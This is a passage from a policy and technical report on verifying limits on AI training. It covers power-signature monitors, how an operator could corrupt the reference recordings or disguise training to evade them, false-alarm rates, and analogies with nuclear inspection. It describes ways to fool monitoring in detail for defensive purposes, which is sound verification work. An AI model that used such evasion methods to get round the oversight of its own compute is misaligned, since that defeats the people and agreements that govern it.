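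Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip draws 300 to 350 watts during permitted inference, 600 watts during training, and 450 watts when the operator disguises the training. A training detector, which must classify each reading as training or inference, may classify the 450-watt reading as inference. A signature check flags it because no permitted work on that chip draws 450 watts.

The check also flags innocent work that the operator forgot to declare. Kimpson notes that unusual readings mean little where almost anything is allowed, so an agreement would have to require the operator to declare every workload. Even then, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, not that it trained a model.

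### Recordings from the inspector's own chips

Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the inspector runs the declared work on similar chips in a cluster it controls and uses recordings of those runs as the reference.

The operator can't tamper with these recordings, but they have to match permitted work on its own chips, and chips of the same model are not identical. *PRISM* (2025) reports measurements on more than 20,000 NVIDIA chips. The time for the same type of matrix multiplication varied by between 1.6 and 14 per cent from chip to chip, and by 1 to 6.5 per cent across repeated runs on a single chip. An inspector who allows for differences between chips has to accept a wider range of readings, which makes it easier for the operator to disguise other work as permitted work.

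The inspector's copies of the chips could also contain a backdoor, especially if the manufacturer is in the operator's country. Baker and colleagues suggest either having the operator convert its code to run on hardware the inspector trusts, or predicting the signature from a model of how the chip works. Fully emulating the chip would be a stricter check, but one expert they interviewed estimated that it would take around 10,000 times the resources of running the chip normally. Baker and colleagues also say an operator might finish a workload in fewer chip-hours than expected without changing its signature. The inspector would then overestimate how much computing time the declared work needed.

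### The test on one H200

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from the supply cable of a single H200. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling, and the hidden work was training under five kinds of disguise. In two, the chip also did inference, either alternating between the two jobs or running them at the same time as separate programs. The others changed the timing of the training steps or lowered the chip's power limit.

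The check reduces each five-second window of current, about a million samples, to 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal but not its size. It then scores the window with an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that Kimpson fitted to 680 windows (57 minutes) of declared work. Each tree splits the data at random points until windows are separated from one another. A window unlike the rest ends up alone after only a few splits. The standard formula is

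score = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and *c* is the number that would be typical for a data set of that size. Unusual windows have a small *h* and so a high score.

Kimpson set the alarm threshold using another 340 windows (28 minutes) of decode and idling from a different day. He chose 0.629, the score that only 5 per cent of these windows exceeded. By the formula, the check flags a window if isolating it takes less than about 67 per cent of the typical number of splits.

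With this threshold, the check flagged every window of side-by-side training and at least 99.9 per cent of the windows under each of the other disguises, although it used no examples of training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones.

Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five overlapping windows. On the test day, training alternated with declared inference, and the monitor caught all 188 complete training episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding the 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still on. This part of the test did not include side-by-side training.

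The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip spent 28.5 minutes on decode and none on prefill, so the test is weak evidence of the false alarm rate on a busy chip. When no alarms occur in *t* hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*t* per hour. For 28.5 minutes that is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day from one chip. Showing that the rate is below one a day would take about three days of decode without an alarm.

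Kimpson fitted a classifier on the same chip with examples of training, and it did nearly as well as the check. Much of the check's success may therefore come from recording on the monitored chip rather than from leaving out examples of training.

The margin was also thin. Side-by-side training came closest to passing when the two programs competed freely for the chip. Its lowest-scoring window scored 0.658 in that case, and a different sample of calibration windows could have put the threshold as high as 0.641. A few windows of honest decode, all at the start of a run, scored above 0.658.

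### Incomplete recordings

The check uses two sets of recordings, one to fit the model and one to set the threshold. Kimpson left some of the declared work out of each set and repeated the test.

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Side-by-side training flagged | The 188 hidden episodes | Result on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | All caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
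| Decode | Decode | 100% | 164 began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | All missed | No alarms |

If both sets contain only decode, the monitor is useless, but the inspector finds out at once because an idle chip sets off an almost constant alarm. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. Leaving out prefill has a similar effect because the check then flags every prefill window.

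The last row of the table shows a failure that gives the inspector no warning. A model fitted only to decode gives idle windows high scores. Half of the windows used to set the threshold are idle, so the threshold rises from 0.569 to 0.786. That is too high to flag hidden training. It is also too high to flag prefill, so the inspector isn't warned that the model was fitted without prefill too. This can happen without cheating if an inspector adds a workload to the recordings used to set the threshold but forgets to add it to those used to fit the model.

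The inspector can expose this fault by giving the monitor a recording of known training. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, while the silent one flagged 0.17 per cent of it.

### Training during the recording

An operator can try to cause a silent failure by training while the inspector records. Very little training is enough if it gets into the recordings that set the threshold, which is defined as the score that 5 per cent of windows exceed. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows of declared work, so training made up just over 5 per cent of the half-hour recording. The threshold rose to the level of the training scores, and detection of the closest side-by-side run fell from 100 per cent to zero.

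A test with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of it. Ordinary training scores higher than the disguised run.

An inspector can make this attack harder by choosing a lower threshold. With a threshold that 10 per cent of the recorded windows exceed, the operator needs 38 windows of training to corrupt it, instead of 18. In Kimpson's test, that setting still caught all 188 episodes, with no false alarms during decode and at most four during idling. If only 1 per cent of the recorded windows exceed the threshold, the operator needs four windows of training.

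The same arithmetic applies to the 1 per cent threshold that Kimpson and colleagues used for the building meter. If an inspector set that threshold from a week of readings at the site, less than two hours of training during that week could raise it to the level of readings produced by training.

Corrupting the recordings used to fit the model takes more training, and the amount depends on what the operator wants to hide. Adding 50 windows of training to the 680 of declared work stopped the check from flagging any full fine-tuning, but it still flagged all LoRA. Hiding the side-by-side run completely took about 1,000 added windows, which made up 60 per cent of the recordings. The added windows in all these tests came from ordinary training runs, so an operator who chose them carefully might need fewer.

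An agreement could create the same weakness by permitting some training. Scher and Thiergart's examples of approved signatures include training GPT-2, a small model from 2019. An inspector who recorded such work would be deliberately including training in the reference, and larger forbidden runs might then pass as permitted ones. Confining permitted training to certain chips and giving those chips a separate reference could limit the damage.

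### Making the recordings trustworthy

Kimpson's main recommendation is that inspectors witness the recording under conditions where the operator can't train. Reading the declared code is not enough, because a second program could be running beside it. The inspector needs to know everything the chip runs during the recording. That is demanding, but easier to arrange than permanent code access because the recording is short and scheduled.

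Screening the finished recordings with a classifier from elsewhere is a weaker option, because such a classifier may reject honest prefill.

The recordings should also come from several days. When Kimpson built a small reference from about four minutes of a single decode run, it flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that run and 29 per cent of decode from other days. The full reference, with recordings from several days, flagged 5 of 850 decode windows across four sessions. It was also much longer and used a different rule for flagging, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

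Part of the variation may come from how chips manage their power. In *PACER*, Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026) studied an AMD MI300X, whose power manager adjusts the clock speed every few milliseconds, but a language model's demands change much faster. When the chip briefly exceeds its rated power, the manager lowers the clock, so the same calculation runs at a different speed the next time. This happened more often in prefill than in decode, which is a concern because Kimpson had no prefill on the test day.

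Jain and colleagues found that capping the clock speed reduced the variation and made prefill faster. An agreement could therefore require a fixed cap during the recording and afterwards, possibly with little burden on the operator. A known clock speed would also help an inspector who uses total energy to limit hidden computing.

Finally, the inspector should test the finished monitor in two ways. The first test uses permitted work that was not part of the reference. It shows whether the reference is missing a workload, unless a raised threshold hides the gap. The second test uses known training to show whether the monitor can still detect anything, but it works only if the training resembles what an operator would try. Kimpson's results suggest using training mixed with inference, since ordinary training is too easy to flag. This second test does require examples of hidden training, but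 only to check the monitor, not to build it.

### The template problem in warhead verification

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors have to confirm that each one is real without learning how it is built. One method compares the radiation from each object with a template, a recording from a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, by Yan and Glaser, contrasts this with checking agreed properties, such as whether an object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Experts generally consider templates harder to cheat, but Yan and Glaser say the most fundamental challenge is proving that the reference warhead is authentic.

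The usual answer is to trust the reference because of how inspectors obtain it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of taking it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that a state's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles, so a warhead that inspectors remove during a surprise visit is probably genuine. Inspectors can also take several warheads from different missiles and compare them.

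Surprise is less helpful at a data center than it is with missiles. A state has its own reasons to keep real warheads on its missiles, but no comparable reason to keep its chips free of hidden training. An inspector who arrived unannounced might therefore record a forbidden run and make it part of the reference. The operator would have less time to prepare a false recording, but the inspector would still have to establish what the chips were running.

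Comparing several chips with each other carries over better. If some of the chips that supposedly do the same work are running hidden training, their recordings should differ from the others' by more than the normal variation. The comparison fails if the operator trains on all of them in the same way.

Both kinds of reference may also contain secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of AI models from physical signals such as magnetic fields and radio emissions, so an operator might object to an inspector taking raw recordings home. Keeping only the 25 numbers per window would remove most of the detail, but Kimpson did not measure how much someone could learn from those numbers.

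Engineers have built warhead inspection devices that take a sensitive measurement but show the inspector only a limited result. Kowitt and colleagues built one from about 500 simple electronic parts, few enough for both sides to check each one. It shows only particle counts from agreed time windows, and a sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness disguises the counts. In a test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the genuine item, from depleted uranium. A device that monitors electrical current needs far more computation than one that counts particles, so both sides would find it harder to check.

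Warhead templates are a weaker precedent than their long history might suggest. The method has worked in trials, but inspectors have not had to rely on it under the treaties between the United States and Russia. Those treaties verified missiles and bombers rather than the warheads themselves, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

### From one small model to a working data center

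Kimpson tested one chip running one small model, whereas Scher and Thiergart considered whole clusters. On a cluster, the inspector would need either a probe for every chip or fewer probes that each cover several chips, which Kimpson did not test. With a shared probe, the normal activity of the other chips could mask hidden training on one of them. The chips would also exchange data, which changes their current and gives the inspector another signal to record.

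A commercial site may serve many models under constantly changing demand. Suppose it serves 50 models, and the inspector records prefill and decode separately for each model, for 15 minutes apiece on three different days. That takes 75 hours of chip time, and the inspector has to repeat part of it whenever the operator changes a model. The inspector could split the recording among several chips if their signatures were similar enough. With a longer list of permitted workloads, fewer kinds of reading count as unusual, so hidden work might be easier to disguise as permitted work. Kimpson did not measure how quickly detection would decline as the list grew.

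The disguises in the experiment also did not adapt to the check, and they did not include diluted LoRA, which was the hardest to detect in the earlier tests on single chips. An operator would know what work the inspector had recorded, because its own chips ran it. It could build a copy of the monitor, score its own training and adjust the disguise until the score fell below the threshold. Without such tuning, the closest side-by-side run came within about 0.03 of the threshold. Matching the declared work might slow the training badly, especially if that work is decode, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Until someone measures that slowdown, an inspector can't tell whether the narrower target would stop a state from hiding its training or only make it use more chips.

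## What an alarm shows and which other checks it needs

When a sensor works as intended and raises an alarm, what the inspector learns about the site depends on the sensor.

| Alarm from | What it establishes | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm tracker on the building's meter | The load rises and falls in a steady cycle | Inference jobs running in unison, or permitted fine-tuning |
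| Classifier on a chip's counters or supply cable | The readings resemble examples of training | Prefill, which loads a chip in much the same way |
| Comparison with recordings of permitted work | The chip did something unlike the recordings | A workload the operator forgot to declare |
| Total energy | The site used more energy than the declared work explains | Operations that the software repeats to save memory |
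| Traffic between groups of chips | The groups exchanged far more than text | Prompt data passing from prefill chips to decode chips |

None of these alarms proves that the operator trained a model. In Kimpson's experiment, the comparison with recordings flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates and so trained nothing. It was also in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time while the chip did undeclared non-AI work. An inspector also cannot use the scores to pick out the worst cases, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

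Proof of training might not be enough to show a violation either. If the agreement allows training runs below a certain size, the inspector still has to show that this run exceeded that size.

The value of an alarm also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that on any given day one site in 1,000 is hiding a run using the disguise that best evaded the building meter. The day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues caught 87 per cent of such runs and raised a false alarm on 0.15 per cent of honest days. In 100,000 days of monitoring, it would raise about 87 true alarms and 150 false ones, so only 37 per cent of alarms would be true. If one site in 100 were cheating, 85 per cent would be. Both figures leave out innocent jobs that happen to have the rhythm of training.

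### How many false alarms inspectors would face

The threshold for a single five-minute window in the building-meter study allows false alarms in 1 per cent of windows. A day has 288 windows, so each meter produces

288 × 0.01 = 2.88 false alarms a day

An honest site would get through a whole day without a false alarm only about 6 per cent of the time. An inspectorate with 100 meters would receive 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. If each took an hour to check, the inspectorate would need 36 people working eight-hour shifts. Monitoring individual chips would produce far more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's error rate implies 88 per chip per day, or 880,000 a day for 10,000 chips.

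Inspectors can avoid most of this work by judging each meter's readings over a whole day. Suppose that one of the 100 sites trains all day with a disguise that hides 73 per cent of windows. Its meter raises about 78 alarms, while the other 99 meters raise about three each, or about 285 in total. Only about one alarm in five is real, but the training site stands out because its meter raises so many more than any other. Inspectors could therefore investigate any meter with ten or more alarms in a day. If the windows are independent, a meter at a site with no hidden training reaches ten on fewer than one day in 1,000.

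Kimpson and colleagues tested a counting rule of this kind and got two false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days. The rule flagged fewer hidden runs than their main day-long test, which raised three false alarms. At the day-long test's rate, 100 meters would produce about one false alarm a week instead of 288 a day.

The inspector would have to restart the main test regularly to keep it sensitive. The test multiplies together a factor for each window, and at an honest site the product typically shrinks by about 18 per cent per window, falling to roughly 10⁻²⁴ after one day. If a hidden run began the next morning, the product would have to rise from that level to 1,000 before it triggered an alarm. Restarting the test every day removes this delay but gives every honest site a new chance of a false alarm each day.

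False alarms at real sites may also come in clusters. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a background load lasting for weeks could make a site's false alarms more correlated than in their simulation. For example, a site that runs the same batch of test questions every night might set off the alarm every night. Adding up the evidence from these alarms would then make the inspector more confident in a wrong conclusion.

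### Hiding among the false alarms

Under the ten-a-day rule, an operator could train openly for 20 minutes a day and usually go unnoticed. This would add four alarms to the usual three, so the total would reach ten on only about 7 per cent of days. But a monthly count would expose the operator, because the site would have about 205 alarms, compared with 86 at an honest site. The operator would also gain little, since a 90-day training run would take almost 18 years at this pace.

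A disguise that exploits a lasting blind spot in the tracker is more dangerous. If the tracker flagged only 2 per cent of windows, as in the hardest simulated runs, a month would bring 173 alarms, twice the number expected from an honest site. But the inspector would have to know the site's normal false-alarm rate very accurately to conclude anything from this. If ordinary changes in demand can move that rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the inspector cannot tell from the count whether the operator is cheating.

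The operator could also try to make inspectors stop taking alarms from its site seriously. It might run permitted jobs in a regular cycle for weeks, let the inspectors investigate the alarms and find nothing, and then start training. This would give an operator hiding training a reason to run loads that imitate it, though Kimpson and colleagues argue that such an operator has none. None of the 2026 experiments included human inspectors, so there is no measurement of how well this would work.

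Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if one side treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating, and cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger. The paper recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

Random audits would make it harder to exploit tired inspectors. Suppose inspectors fully investigate 5 per cent of all alarms, chosen at random, however routine they look. With 100 meters, that is about 14 investigations a day. If a run causes 78 alarms a day, there is a 98 per cent chance that inspectors will investigate at least one of them on the first day. If an operator causes only four a day, the chance reaches 99.8 per cent within a month. The method works only if inspectors can establish what the chips were doing at the time of the alarm.

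### How nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly

Nuclear inspectors grade unclear findings using terms defined in the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the IAEA, the international agency that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Anything that needs clarification or follow-up is an implementation issue. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in an operator's records, or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. If nobody can find an innocent cause for a discrepancy, the agency may determine that nuclear material is missing. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state.

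Kimpson likens an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, because an alarm triggers an investigation without establishing a violation. But the IAEA assesses each issue before treating it as a possible anomaly, so the lowest grade seems to fit a single flagged window better. An AI agreement could reserve the higher grades for evidence that has built up over a day or that the operator can't explain.

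The IAEA also counts denial of access and signs of tampering with its equipment as possible anomalies, so a state can't improve its position by obstructing the follow-up. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself.

The IAEA bases its conclusion about each state on everything it knows about that state, so no single reading decides the outcome. The evidence includes declarations, inspection results, satellite images and information from other governments. Internal committees review the findings, and the agency does not publish them as verdicts on individual sensors. It reviews each conclusion every year.

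Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses to a suspected AI violation. The inspector starts by asking for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts. If doubt remains, the inspector checks more of the chips, workloads and staff at the suspect site. The next step is more intrusive access, which could end with the inspector reading the operator's code. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. That would stop any violation at the declared sites, but at a high economic cost.

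They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a state from splitting one large violation into many ambiguous ones. Such penalties could easily punish an honest state. A state with 100 meters would face about 55 false alarms a year from the day-long test. If each brought a tenth of the full penalty, an honest state would incur the equivalent of more than five full penalties a year. It would be fairer to penalise only findings that remain unexplained after an investigation.

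The comparison with nuclear inspections fails when inspectors look for evidence after the event. Nuclear inspectors can recount the material if a finding is unclear, although this is slow and expensive, but a finished computation leaves no material to recount. The IAEA also normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of the additional access it uses to resolve questions, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for certain other checks. Either notice period would give a data center operator enough time to stop a program, which takes seconds.

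Investigators of an AI alarm therefore need records that the operator could not change afterwards, such as the hashes from network taps. The IAEA uses a simpler arrangement called a mailbox declaration, in which the operator of a nuclear plant regularly sends operating data to a secure electronic mailbox. This helps inspectors carry out random visits at short notice. A data center could send a list of its current jobs in the same way, so that its operator couldn't invent an explanation after an alarm.

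### What other checks can add

Each of the checks below covers a particular weakness of telemetry.

| Further check | Weakness it covers | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | An unusual reading means little without a list of permitted work | The operator can lie |
| Re-execution of sampled work | The operator may declare work that never ran and use the energy for training | It tests only declared work, and an operator may be able to fake results |
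| Chip counts and cameras | Sensors at one site reveal nothing about chips elsewhere | Older chips may be missing from the records |
| Surprise visits | Extra power feeds, energy stores and altered cables can distort readings | The operator can stop a program before inspectors arrive |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Some disguises may leave no usable trace in the readings | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |

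Declarations and re-execution work best together, because re-execution tests whether the declarations are true. If the inspector knows the clock speed, re-execution also reduces how much computing an operator could hide within a site's energy use. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to produce convincing results for work it never did, so re-execution needs further tests.

Visits are most useful for finding things that can't disappear in seconds. Baker and colleagues suggest copying another nuclear practice, in which inspectors check a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. In a data center, such a check could also reveal a power feed that bypasses the meter.

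Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 94 per cent. For a group of 20, the chance falls to 18 per cent, so a state planning a violation would probably keep the group small and watch it closely.

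Automation could also reduce the number of people who know about a project. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement might require AI systems that do engineering work to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers. Tampering with sensors or chips also creates accomplices who could report it. This is a good reason to combine human sources with technical checks, even if neither is reliable alone.

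### Checks that fail together

Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring at the chip, cluster and building levels forces an operator to evade all three at once, which adds to the effort and expense of evasion. How much the inspector gains depends on whether the levels fail independently. Two sensors that each miss 13 per cent of hidden runs would together miss only 1.7 per cent if they failed for unrelated reasons, but still 13 per cent if the same disguise defeated both.

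A building meter and a probe on a supply cable pick up different signals, so they should complement each other well, but none of the 2026 studies tried both on the same run. Several other combinations have a common weakness:

- Re-execution and comparison with recordings both start from the declared code. If the operator has designed that code to conceal training, the work may pass both checks.
- Signed readings from a chip and re-execution on the inspector's own copies of that chip both depend on the manufacturer. A backdoor in the design could affect both.
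- Chip counts and site sensors both miss chips that were never on record.
- Cameras, visits and interviews all need the host state's cooperation, and a state that is about to cheat can withdraw it.

Intelligence agencies can work without that cooperation, and their sources may reach sites that inspectors don't know about. But Baker and colleagues point out that other countries may find it hard to verify what an agency reports. A government that is convinced of a violation could therefore fail to persuade its partners.

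### How much weight telemetry should carry

Rahman and Tajdari give telemetry the most weight. They conclude that defenders are "structurally favored" because their classifier learned to detect every disguise once it had seen examples, and because an operator can't remove the physical traces of training without giving up the weight updates.

That conclusion depends on protected counters, which current chips lack. Seeing examples helps the inspector only if the inspector gets them in time. A state that tests its disguise in secret and uses it once may finish training before the classifier's next update. The argument is stronger for a company, which has to earn money from its chips and may face many rounds of monitoring.

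Baker and colleagues list workload classification as one of 15 supplementary measures. They consider it valuable but too coarse to fully verify either that declared work is genuine or that a site did nothing else. They give sensors a larger role in accounting for computing, where the inspector compares a site's measured activity with declared work that re-execution has confirmed. Even then, they expect the method to suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. They also see more use for classification when an agreement's rules are narrow, such as when it restricts only the development of new models. An inspector could then separate development from other work and examine only the development in detail.

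Cankaya thinks aggregate figures, such as a model's total training operations or the share of computing that goes to training, would not be enough for an agreement between rival states. Such an agreement might require every model to be reported and approved before use, and might ban certain uses. The hardest violation to detect would be the use of an approved model for forbidden work, because the chips would perform the same kind of calculation as in permitted use. Cankaya therefore wants records that identify every pass of data through a model, and asks readers of the draft whether this is too ambitious.

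Aggregate figures may be enough for the agreement considered here, because a limit on large training runs doesn't require the inspector to know what each user asked a model to do. But Cankaya's doubt about such figures still applies to hidden training, since a power meter and a verified number format alone could let the operator hide more than a whole machine's worth of computing per chip.

Kimpson's approach comes closest to treating telemetry as an early warning. Inspectors use an alarm to decide where to look, then use other evidence to determine whether the operator broke the agreement. They can therefore tolerate some false alarms, and a cheap meter can be worthwhile even if it misses some runs. Rahman and Tajdari likewise expect a regulator to set the classifier's threshold low to catch more training, even though this causes more false alarms.

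This seems the best use of the present methods, but it doesn't help much when there are no alarms, because a monitor with a corrupted reference can also fail to raise one. An agency that had to certify a state's compliance each year would therefore still need chip counts, re-execution and tests of its own sensors, even after a year without alarms.
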